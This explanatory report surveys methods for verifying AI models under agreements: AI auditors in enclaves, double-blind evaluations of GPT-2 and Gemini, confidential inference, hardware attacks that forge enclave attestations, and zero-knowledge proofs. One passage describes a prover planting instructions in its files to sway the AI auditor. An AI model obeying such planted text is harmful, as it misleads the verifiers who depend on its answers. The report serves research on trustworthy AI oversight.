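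The IAEA's original nuclear safeguards system focused on the facilities that states had declared, and Baker reports that it repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system considerably.

AI chips offer a starting point for finding secret AI work. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, so outsiders can estimate how many chips a country has. Harack and colleagues point out that the more of those chips a state can account for, the fewer it can have left for secret work. Satellites, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers could help find the rest. But satellite images can show the rough size of a data centre, not what its chips are computing. If developers learn to train large models across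 many small sites, the search will be harder.

Some states may also have legitimate reasons to hide a site, since a rival that knew where their military computers were could more easily plan an attack. Harack and colleagues suggest putting such computers in sealed shipping containers. Both sides would inspect a container at a shared facility. The owner could then move it to a secret location, and the container would keep sending evidence of the work its computers were doing. They call the idea highly speculative, partly because the evidence might reveal the location.

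### AI auditors that answer in one word

Some checks call for judgment, and Harack and colleagues consider using human assessors for disputes that software can't settle. In the most extreme version, the assessors would live and work in an isolated facility for years so that they couldn't pass on what they had learned. Harack and colleagues think this would be unworkable in most cases.

Sastre's imaginary warhead expert avoided that problem by losing all memory of the visit. An AI model acting as the auditor can come close to this, because its operator can restrict what it reports and erase everything else afterwards. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype of such an auditor, built at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder.

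The prover first commits to its files by hashing each one. The verifier's AI agent breaks a broad question into simple ones. A second AI agent, the auditor, is meant to run inside an enclave. It searches the prover's files and answers each question with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a fixed filter blocks anything else. The prover and the auditor both sign a running hash of everything they exchange. The auditor's reasoning goes into a log that only the prover can decrypt.

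Limiting the possible answers also limits how much information can leak. A choice among four answers carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits, which is far too little to copy a model's weights. But a single "true" could still confirm a valuable trade secret. Rowstron notes that the prover could reduce this risk by asking to approve each question in advance, but this would also show the prover what the verifier is looking for.

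Rowstron tested the prototype on the code behind 21 published computer science papers, treating the public code as secret. When the verifier received the right paper, the auditor's answers indicated that the code fully implemented the paper in 18 cases, and that there was good evidence the code had produced the paper's results in 19. Rowstron looked into the five unexpected answers and thought they were correct. When the verifier received a randomly chosen wrong paper, all 42 answers to these two questions were "no".

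A random paper is easy to spot as a fake. Rowstron got better evidence of the auditor's ability by using it on the prototype's own code. The auditor found that an early draft of the paper described limits on the number of questions, but the code did not yet include them.

The system was less reliable on vaguer questions, such as whether the code seemed complete and whether it was production quality. The answers should not have depended on the paper, yet 18 of 63 changed when the verifier received the wrong paper. Rowstron puts the share at less than 20 per cent, which is true only if the total includes the 42 answers about the papers themselves.

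As a further check, Rowstron gave a coding tool full access to the same material. It agreed with every answer about whether the code matched the paper, but disagreed with 11 of the vaguer answers. The prototype had rated one project complete, but the coding tool found that the project's source files were empty shells. The comparison probably missed some errors, because both systems used Google's Gemini models and may miss the same things.

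A dishonest prover could also plant instructions in its files that persuade the auditor to give a favourable answer. Rowstron accepts that this might work, but argues that the prover would leave signed evidence of the attempt. The risk of leaving such evidence could deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but it is less likely to deter a state, especially as the verifier can't read the detailed log unless the prover decrypts it.

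The experiment checked ordinary software, not AI models. Cankaya thinks a similar auditor could work in an audit room, where it would have to resist the same kind of manipulation. The prototype was also less private than the design. Rowstron used a Gemini model outside the auditor's own computer, so Google received any parts of the files that the auditor sent to the model. A smaller model could run entirely inside an enclave, but would probably make more mistakes. The test computer did not support enclaves, so Rowstron simulated one.

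## How can trusted hardware let an outsider test a sealed model?

Rowstron had to simulate an enclave, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out real ones to businesses with sensitive data. Since 2024 a few evaluators have used them to test AI models. Like a warhead information barrier, an enclave takes in secrets and releases only an agreed answer. The main difference is that inspectors would have had to examine an information barrier themselves, whereas the users of an enclave rely on a signed report from the chip and on the company that made it.

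### Inside an enclave

Anyone who rents a computer in a data centre normally has to trust the operator not to read their data, and not to run a different program and send back false results.

An enclave protects the data by encrypting the computer's memory. Two common types, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, isolate a whole virtual machine (a software imitation of a computer). As Trask and colleagues explain, the chip creates a new key each time the virtual machine starts, encrypts everything in memory with it, and destroys the key when the machine stops. An operator who copied the memory would get only unreadable data. The hardware also turns off the debugging features that would let someone watch the program run, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic.

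Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the computer's main processor, so the protection has to cover both. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with this protection. The main processor encrypts data before sending it, and the GPU decrypts it inside its own protected memory.

The outsider also needs proof of which program the chip is running. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the first layer of software. Each layer then hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. The chip signs these hashes, called measurements, to produce a report called an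 attestation.

A verifier could also ask TRIS for a hash of its software, but had to compare it with the hash from an identical machine. Enclave users can instead compile the published source code and calculate the expected measurement. This requires a reproducible build, which always turns the same source code into exactly the same file. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest person can expose a substitution by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch.

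### A test from start to finish

Trask and colleagues describe a full test using PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the evaluator prepares the questions and the marking code. Either side can share a mock version with invented contents, so that the other can write code that fits.
2. One side rents an enclave and starts it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
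3. Each side sends the enclave a fresh random number and asks for an attestation. The report has to include that number, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. Each side then checks the signature and compares the measurements with those it expects.
4. The report also contains a public key that the enclave has just created. Each side uses this key to open an encrypted connection that only this enclave can read, and sends its files.
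5. Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave runs the test only after both have approved.
6. The enclave sends the result to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand.

The developer can also keep the encrypted weights in ordinary storage and release only the key. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, a key service checks the enclave's attestation, then sends the key encrypted so that only that enclave can read it. The service would not release the key to a different program, because that program's measurement would be different.

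In the classic example of such a computation, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that takes in two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and stops. Both read the program, check that the enclave is running it, and send in their balances.

Testing a model is harder because the code may be secret too. The developer may want to hide how the model works, and the evaluator may want to hide how it marks the answers. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code. Software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers, and that none of those functions can send data out. The evaluator can then be confident that the hidden code won't leak the questions, but not that it runs the same way in the test as in ordinary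 use.

### Whom the verifier has to trust

Enclaves reduce the number of people a verifier must trust, but every step still depends on somebody.

| Step | Whom the verifier trusts | What the verifier trusts them to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the code | Its writers and reviewers | Leave no flaw or hidden way to leak the questions |
| Start the enclave | The cloud operator | Not attack the hardware in its own building |
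| Measure the software | The chip makers | Build chips that measure correctly, and keep the signing keys secret |
| Check the attestation | Whoever runs the checking service, unless the verifier does it alone | Reject a false or outdated report |
| Load the model | The developer | Supply the right weights |
| Release the result | The writers and reviewers of the code again | Send out only what both sides agreed |

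The assumption that the cloud operator and the chip maker won't conspire is less reassuring for Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, because Amazon is both. Enclaves also depend on the chips having no serious flaws, and researchers have found several.

The chip maker supplies the lowest layers of software as closed code that nobody else can rebuild. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable because every user of the hardware gets the same code, so a cloud operator can't give one victim a special version. The verifier can also refuse any version older than a chosen one.

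*Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI*, a review of enclaves on Google's cloud by the security firm CENSUS, found that basic isolation and attestation worked as intended. But the reviewers had no source code for the firmware that starts the virtual machine, so they couldn't tell what the firmware does, even though they could see its measurement.

### A rehearsal with GPT-2

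OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tried the idea in a 2024 pilot, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Neither side risked a real secret, because GPT-2, an old and openly published model, stood in for one of Anthropic's own, and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's confidential questions.

Each organisation kept its file on its own server, next to a mock version. The enclave ran on an AMD processor and an H100 in Microsoft's cloud, and services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation. A researcher wrote the test code using the mock files, and both organisations read and signed it. The enclave then received the real files, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

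With everyone on the same call, writing the test, agreeing on it and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Human work took the other 96 per cent or so, even though the test had just five questions and the model was public. The total doesn't include the time each organisation needed to approve the pilot.

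The participants found that the process showed them too much technical detail. They wanted something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without users having to read the certificates. The pilot also let the researcher see the model's full design, which didn't matter for GPT-2 but would for a commercial model.

The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it in an enclave. It left open whether a company would trust an enclave with a valuable model.

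### Publishing a score that anyone can check

Regulators and customers may want to check an evaluator's result themselves. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for this, designed at the University of Cambridge. An enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the score to hashes of the model, the questions and the test code. The statement goes into a public log, so anyone can confirm that a model with this hash got this score without seeing the model or the questions.

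Customers can talk to the model through a second enclave, which checks the weights against the log before loading them and signs each answer together with the question and the model's score. If the model does something the audit should have caught, the customer has evidence to show a regulator.

The Cambridge team built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which did not provide a GPU. The team used it to test Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on general knowledge, summarising articles and responding to toxic messages, with 500 questions for each. The team first reduced each weight to 4 bits to save memory. The table compares the enclave with the same kind of processor outside an enclave, and with a GPU that ran the model at 16 bits. A token is a word or part of a word.

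| | Enclave, no GPU | No enclave, no GPU | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, a 200-token answer takes almost two minutes in the enclave and one second on the GPU.

Most of the extra cost came from running the model without a GPU. The enclave itself made the model about 10 per cent slower and slightly more than doubled the cost, because it needed a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues give the extra cost compared with a GPU as 21.7 times, but that figure matches the processor without an enclave. According to their table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU.

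The 4-bit version creates another difficulty, because the developer may want to offer customers the full model. In the Cambridge design, an enclave can make the smaller version and sign a statement linking its hash to that of the original. This proves where the smaller version came from, but not that the two behave alike, so the test score applies only to the smaller version. The gap of 7.5 percentage points in general knowledge is a reason for caution, although the GPU run also allowed the model more text at a time, which may explain part of the gap.

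Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each reader can choose which signature to trust. This makes a score harder to fake, but it also puts the weights and questions into more enclaves, and a breach of any one would leak them. Cankaya's audit room makes the same tradeoff, but relies on guarded walls to prevent leaks.

### The double-blind test of Gemini

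In 2026, Google allowed outsiders to test a commercial model in this way. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the project for Google DeepMind on 27 August. "Double-blind" here means that the evaluator can't see the weights and the developer can't see the questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* also calls the tests a world first. Both organisations took part, so neither is an independent source, but the claim is plausible because the 2024 pilot used only public material.

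AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with the AILuminate questions, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own private questions, which were meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The model ran on a single H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, attached to an Intel processor with TDX, in Google's Confidential Space service. The attested software was Google's code for running Gemini, NVIDIA's tools for checking the GPU, and PySyft. AVERI encrypted its questions beforehand and decrypted the model's answers afterwards.

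AVERI therefore received the model's answers, which tell an evaluator much more than a pass or fail. It learned about as much about the model as an ordinary user could by asking the same questions. But because Google couldn't see the questions, it couldn't use them to spot attempts to copy the model through its answers, as a provider usually would. The risk of copying is small with a fixed set of test questions, but would grow if evaluators could ask as many as they liked.

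In their technical report on the tests, Trask and colleagues describe three shortcomings. The first is that part of Google's own code was neither inspected nor checked by the enclave against an approved list. The team had hoped to run Gemini using only functions from open-source libraries, which would have allowed the enclave to check all the hidden parts, but rewriting the code proved too much work.

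Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system exactly, because each build includes private signing keys that they don't have. Google does publish the source code and expected measurements, and others have validated its build process.

Google's services also signed and checked the attestation. By the time of the announcement, customers of Confidential Space could already have Intel check attestations instead, according to *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, June 2026). A later test could use Intel's service and depend less on Google.

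Because Google had so many roles, AVERI had good protection only against its questions accidentally entering training data, and much less against Google deliberately trying to read them. Accidental leakage is probably the more realistic danger for a benchmark.

The technical report gives no price for the tests. It cites an NVIDIA estimate that the enclave adds less than 5 per cent to the computing, and identifies legal agreements and code review as the main burden. This is consistent with the 2024 pilot, in which the machines were idle most of the time. *Auditor in a box* argues that such problems arise at every level of trust, because any two parties, from a friendly developer and its auditor to two hostile states, must agree on what the box should do and what happens when it is wrong.

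### Serving customers from an enclave

Few companies would install enclaves just for occasional audits, but enclaves have a larger commercial use in "confidential inference", which means running a trained model inside an enclave to answer requests. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a developer could run its model in another company's data centre without revealing the model to that company. The same system can also hide customers' questions from both companies.

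Their design centres on a program that loads and runs a model. The program contains no secrets, so all sides can read its source code. Everything specific to the model, including its weights and architecture, arrives encrypted. The customer checks the attestation and encrypts a question so that only the enclave can read it.

A service built this way could also run audits, because an outside evaluator is in almost the same position as a customer with a confidential question. Keeping the loading program separate from the model would help with the closed-code problem in the Gemini test. However, Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat hiding the questions and letting customers verify the program as optional. A developer could protect its weights from the data centre and still read every question, which would not help an evaluator with a secret test.

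The design paper discusses the key that decrypts the weights at length, because anyone with both the key and the encrypted file has the model. There are three places to keep the key.

- **The cloud company's key service** is the most convenient. But the cloud company could then get at the key, and so could an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account.
- **The developer's own server** removes that risk, but the developer has to build a secure key service and connect to it over an outside network.
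- **The enclave** can create the key and never let it leave. A report from the research organisation RAND requires this for models that need the strongest protection, but it is difficult to build.

For especially dangerous models, the developer could also keep the key service offline except when the enclave needs to load the weights. If someone discovers a flaw in an enclave program, the developer has to withdraw that program's access to the key, or a thief could start the old version and use the flaw to steal the weights. CENSUS found no way to withdraw this access on Google's cloud for keys stored inside the virtual machine.

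Companies are already building systems of this kind. Lugani and Narjala describe how Apple is extending Private Cloud Compute, its service for handling AI requests privately, to enclaves in Google's data centres. Demand for private AI services helps evaluators because it funds hardware and software that audits alone probably couldn't support.

### How large a model fits

A single H100 was enough for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but the largest models need many GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that GPU enclaves could not yet span several chips. Since then, enclaves in published tests have spanned up to about eight GPUs in one machine.

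Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown on eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs. Both authors work for Confidential.ai. They ran each task with the protection on and off, using the same machine and files.

| Task | Slowdown from the enclave |
|---|---|
| One GPU, well-configured software | Under 1% |
| One GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
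| 229-billion-weight model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| 229-billion-weight model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The GPUs calculate as fast inside the enclave as outside it, and the delay comes from encrypted communication. Each instruction from the main processor to the GPU takes about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5, and a model may need hundreds of instructions to produce one token. In a test program that sent about 181 instructions per step, the enclave made each step 2.4 times as long. When the GPU instead replayed a recording of all the instructions, the enclave made the step only 4 per cent longer. Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange data, all of which must be encrypted.

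Enclaves slow tests that look inside a model more than they slow normal use. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclaves, describe an experiment by Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. The experiment ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight H200 GPUs. The enclave slowed normal use by 6.7 per cent. When a research tool copied out the model's internal activity, the slowdown from the enclave rose to 33.4 per cent, because the tool doesn't work with recorded instructions.

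The tool adds more running time than the enclave does. For another model, McCann-Sayles and Verma report that a task took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and the enclave. They expect that a better design could record most of the instructions and leave out only the layers under study.

Inspecting a model's internals also makes it harder to decide what may leave the enclave, because internal activity can reveal much more about a model than its answers do. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a standard interface that would give evaluators the signals they need without the raw weights, along with controls on what they could take away. An evaluator would get more evidence than AVERI did, but the developer would have to accept a greater risk of leaks.

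Memory limits the size of the model that can be tested. Each B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight have 1,464 gigabytes. At one byte per weight, they can hold at most about 1.4 trillion weights, and fewer in practice because working data also takes up memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the largest models already had up to a few trillion weights.

None of these trials ran a model across several machines, which larger models would require. Trask and colleagues name this as their next step. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure it, but expect it to be harder inside enclaves. It could also create a new leak. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal something about the model even when the messages are encrypted.

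Asad and Grunseid's low figures measure the overhead of the protection, assuming it works. They assumed the chips were secure and did not test them against an attacker.

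## How has trusted hardware been broken?

Researchers have repeatedly broken the enclaves of both Intel and AMD, in several cases with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Some attacks leaked secrets from an enclave. Others let an attacker forge attestations, the signed reports used to show an outsider which program the enclave is running.

### Leaked secrets and forged reports

A leak harms whoever owns the secret. If a cloud operator reads a model's weights out of an enclave, the developer loses control of the model, but the verifier can still rely on the score because the agreed test ran on the agreed model.

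A developer who has copied a chip's signing key can forge an attestation about any program on any computer. The developer could test a harmless substitute model, or skip the test and invent a score, and the verifier's checks would all pass. The forgery works even if the weights and the questions stay secret.

Forged reports can also leak secrets, because the attacker chooses the key that the other side uses to encrypt its files. A developer who forged a report could read the evaluator's secret questions. If a developer trusted a forged report from somebody else's machine and sent its weights there, the forger could read the weights.

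An operator who controls the software around an enclave can sometimes work out its contents from patterns in its encrypted memory, without forging anything. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) cites as one example CipherSteal, a 2025 attack that recovered a neural network's input data. In an AI evaluation, that data would be the secret questions. HyperTheft, a 2024 attack, extracted a model's weights.

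### Cheaper attacks on memory

In 2018, a software-only attack called Foreshadow extracted attestation keys from SGX, Intel's older enclave technology, and Intel had to update its processors. Physical attacks seemed less of a threat because they looked expensive. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) reports that earlier work put the cost of equipment for watching the traffic between a processor and its memory at about $170,000.

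When Intel moved SGX from PCs to servers, it raised the amount of memory an enclave could protect from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. A large model needs that much space, but the change required simpler encryption, which always produces the same output for the same data at the same memory address. An observer can't read the data directly, but can see when a value recurs and may be able to deduce secrets from that. The server version also no longer protects against someone altering the memory or restoring old contents.

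The table lists the main attacks since 2024.

| Attack | Products | Access and cost | Loss | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | Usually physical, under $10 | Protected data, forged attestations | Firmware update |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical, under €50 | Protected data | No fix, out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX | Physical, under $1,000 | Attestation keys | No fix, out of scope |
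| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical, under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, other secret keys on both | No fix, out of scope |
| Fabricked (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | Protected data, forged attestations | Updates |
| BadFuse (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP on third-generation EPYC chips | Control of the host's software and firmware | The secret behind all of a chip's attestation keys | No action |

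The BadRAM attack used a memory module that misreported its own size to the processor. In ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*, the researchers say they could fake attestation reports and insert backdoors into any virtual machine protected by AMD's system. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists processors from two generations as affected. SecurityWeek reports that AMD released firmware updates and that the researchers confirmed the updates fixed the problem.

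A year later, Battering RAM got around the new defences, and this time AMD announced no fix. The attackers placed a small device between the processor and the memory. The Belgian university KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack, puts the device's cost at less than 50 euros.

WireTap, which researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published at about the same time, used a device that read data without altering it. The attack extracted the key SGX uses for attestation, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that this took less than 45 minutes. The researchers then used a forged attestation to join the test version of a blockchain network and obtained the network's master secret.

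WireTap and Battering RAM worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. In October 2025 the WireTap team extended its work to DDR5, the type in current servers, and called the new attack TEE.fail. Intel confirmed in a security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), that the attack affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and Xeon 6.

Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines with the highest trust rating. In one demonstration, they signed a TDX report containing nonsensical measurements, and the report passed Intel's standard checks. On AMD's newest chips, they extracted the signing key of a program inside the enclave rather than an attestation key. AMD had added a feature to hide encrypted memory from a hostile operator's software, but it doesn't stop someone who attaches a device to the memory itself.

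### Borrowed reports from Nvidia GPUs

None of these attacks broke into an Nvidia GPU, but TEE.fail defeated the protection around one. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that the GPU's protection fails if the Intel or AMD enclave in the main processor fails.

Chuang and colleagues forged the Intel report and presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one an interface to a language model, then passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any enclave.

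This matters for AI evaluations because the Gemini test relied on the same combination of Intel's TDX and an Nvidia GPU. The newer Blackwell GPUs may have the same weakness, because the verifier still checks reports from both Intel and Nvidia in the setup that Asad and Grunseid describe.

Gu and colleagues, at IBM and Ohio State University, also examined the H100's defences and found that it encrypts the contents of some control messages between the processor and the GPU, but leaves most of the accompanying information readable. A hostile operator could follow this traffic and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some messages. The operator could also infer the size of large data transfers from how long they took. The host could still read values from 1,042 of about 4.2 million positions in the GPU's control registers, and Nvidia has not published what they all do.

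These flaws didn't expose any weights or let anyone forge a report. But Gu and colleagues could not assess the software that ordinary AI programs use to send work to the GPU, because Nvidia keeps it closed. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes another gap in the H100, which leaves data unencrypted in the GPU's memory and on the direct links between GPUs. The paper says that Nvidia's next generation encrypts both. The H100's memory sits inside the chip's package, and Gu and colleagues think that anyone who opened the package to read it would probably destroy the chip.

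### Attacks without physical access

Physical security does not help against an attack that needs only software. Tom's Hardware reports that one such attack, Fabricked, gave a malicious cloud operator full access to the memory of virtual machines that AMD's SEV-SNP was supposed to protect, and let the operator forge those machines' attestations. The attack worked every time and required no code to run inside the victim's virtual machine. Shen and Qin report that AMD has issued updates against this and several similar attacks.

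The BadFuse attack is harder to repair because it exposes the secret from which a chip derives its attestation keys. AMD's earlier enclaves had one permanent key per chip. An attacker who extracted it through a flaw in old firmware could sign reports that appeared to come from new firmware, and no update could prevent this.

AMD therefore made the keys depend on the firmware version. In simplified form, the secret for version v is

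k_v = H^(255−v)(r),

where r is a root secret inside the chip and H is a hash function that the chip applies 255 − v times. The secret for version 11 is the result of 244 hashes and the one for version 10 the result of 245. Anyone who has the secret for version 11 can hash it once more to get the one for version 10. But nobody can reverse a hash, so an attacker who breaks into version 10 cannot sign as version 11.

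Shen and Qin extracted r from a third-generation EPYC processor. With r, an attacker can calculate the secret for every firmware version, including those AMD has not yet released. Requiring the latest firmware therefore doesn't protect a verifier, because the attacker can forge a report that lists that version.

AMD replied that it did not need to act because the attack starts from a vulnerability it had already disclosed. That reply is unconvincing because AMD designed the versioned keys to limit the damage when someone breaks into old firmware, and Shen and Qin showed that they fail to do so on these chips. A cautious verifier could refuse attestations from this whole generation of chips. The researchers did not demonstrate the attack on later generations.

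### What the chip makers promise

Intel and AMD don't promise to stop every physical attack. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that memory encryption should protect against somebody who removes a memory module and reads it elsewhere. Both companies exclude attacks that connect a device to a running machine. AMD gives this as its reason for not fixing Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*) or TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Nvidia also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening a chip to probe its memory.

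The companies sometimes fix a physical attack anyway. In December 2025, AMD released updates against one that could let an attacker run code on its security processor, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the attack as outside what the product promises. TEE.fail is harder to fix because the weakness is in the circuit that encrypts the memory. Intel has indicated that an update cannot change that circuit, so Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

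The exclusion makes sense for the chip makers' usual customers. A bank that rents an enclave from a large cloud company mainly wants protection from hackers and dishonest employees. The cloud company has no obvious reason to attack its own servers, and if anyone found out, it would lose far more business than it could gain.

A developer that tests its model in its own data centre has a motive to cheat and can open the machine whenever it likes, since the guards work for the developer. A $1,000 attack device also costs very little compared with training a leading model. The main deterrent is that several employees might have to know about the attack, and one of them could reveal it. That might worry a company, but a state could probably choose people it trusted.

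*Attestable Audit* (2026) therefore recommends that neither side host the machine, even though an enclave's formal guarantees do not depend on who runs it. A developer hosting the machine could forge results, and a hostile evaluator hosting it could steal the developer's secrets. The paper suggests using a cloud company with no stake in the result, which the Gemini test did not do.

Rival states would find it harder to agree on a neutral cloud. The largest cloud companies and the makers of these chips are American. The Ritual engineer argues that the US government could defeat the protection by secretly compelling a cloud company to collect data around an enclave and a chip maker to hand over its keys. The engineer admits to speculating that the chip makers keep such keys, but a foreign government could not rule it out.

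### Guarding the machine

The simplest remedy is to keep attackers away from the hardware, and the large cloud companies already do this. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. This should stop most outsiders, but TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, according to the Ritual engineer, so a malicious employee could carry it out during a short visit.

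A tamper-evident enclosure could help where the verifier does not trust the guards. Inspectors would seal the server in a case that records any attempt to open it. The welded case of TRIS, a warhead detector, was meant to reveal tampering in a similar way. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could use such enclosures to certify machines outside the cloud. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes early work on detecting tampering through the physical properties of the hardware. For AI evaluations, these are still proposals. A state prover would have plenty of time to look for a way around the seals, and the enclosure would have to let in power and cooling.

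### Proving where a machine is

Guarding a building helps a distant verifier only if the machine is actually inside it, and an attestation shows which program is running but not where. The Ritual engineer writes that anyone could take the startup software that Google publishes for its TDX machines, run it at home and produce a report that looks as if it came from Google's cloud. Google's Confidential Space, which AVERI used, however, adds Google's signature.

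Rezabek and colleagues built a more general check that combines the Intel enclave's report with one from a separate security chip certified by the cloud company. The enclave's report includes a hash of the chip's public key, and the verifier checks that the two reports match. Someone who cheated by running the program elsewhere would have a valid Intel report but no matching report from a chip certified by the cloud company.

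The researchers tested the system on Intel machines in Google's cloud and found the extra delay acceptable. They also proved that it ties a program to its location even if the software around the enclave is hostile. But the proof assumes that the cloud company protects the hardware and certifies only its own machines, so the system does not protect against a cloud company that is also the prover. The system does not yet work with AMD's enclaves, which lack some of the measurements it needs.

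Intel is working on a simpler statement of ownership. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), still a draft in July 2026, defines a signed message that links a particular machine to a named owner. Intel's software makes these statements valid for five years by default, and the format has no built-in way to cancel one early. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also proposes having organisations vouch for machines, on the grounds that waiting for better hardware is unrealistic.

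In a stricter version, the verifier would accept reports only from a list of processors that it knows are in secure places. Chuang and colleagues say that several blockchain projects are already introducing such lists or checks on location. This approach seems well suited to AI evaluations, which need only a few machines. An evaluator could inspect those machines once and refuse reports from any others, as long as someone it trusts guards the inspected machines afterwards.

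### Revoking keys and replacing chips

A chip maker can revoke a key that it knows has been stolen. Nvidia runs an online service that the verifier uses to check whether each certificate is still valid. But a dishonest prover who had extracted a key from its own machine would not report it. The keys in the TEE.fail experiment came from machines that Intel rated as fully trusted. Even after a revocation, the same attack could extract the machine's new key.

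A lasting repair would need new processors that encrypt the same data differently each time it is written to memory. Intel's PC version of SGX did this, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Chuang and colleagues say more research is needed to protect the large memories of modern servers in the same way.

New processors would still be closed designs that outsiders cannot fully check. At the AViD workshop, Quintus Kilbourn of the software company Flashbots presented ways to develop open hardware that people could inspect more easily. Adam Chlipala of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that mathematical proofs of correctness could remove many flaws from chips and software if they took less work to produce. Both ideas are at an early stage, and an open design would not by itself show that a factory had built the chip as designed.

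The workshop summary concludes that attestations from an adversary's own data centre are probably not enough against a determined state. It suggests combining them with evidence from outside the chips, such as measurements of power use. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the problem because the verifier can check a proof without trusting the machine that produced it.

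## What can zero-knowledge proofs show about a model, and at what cost?

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on trusted hardware, so a developer can make one in its own building with nobody watching. For an AI model, the basic proof shows that the weights behind a published commitment produce a certain output from a certain input. Proving a claim about a test score or training combines many such statements. The main drawback is that even the best systems of 2026 need dozens of times as much computing as running the model.

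### Turning a layer into equations

A model is a stack of layers, each of which mostly multiplies numbers by weights and adds up the products. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the developer first multiplies every fraction by a fixed scale factor and rounds the result.

Take a layer with two weights, 0.52 and −0.31, and two inputs, 1.50 and 0.79. With a scale factor of 100, these become 52, −31, 150 and 79, and the layer computes

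52 × 150 − 31 × 79 = 5,351.

Each product contains the scale factor twice, so the layer has to divide by 100. The result is 53.51, which rounds to 54, or 0.54 in the original units.

A proof system can check additions and multiplications directly, but not divisions. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, use an equation instead. If b is the result of dividing a by c and rounding to the nearest whole number, there is a remainder r such that

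2a + c = 2c·b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c.

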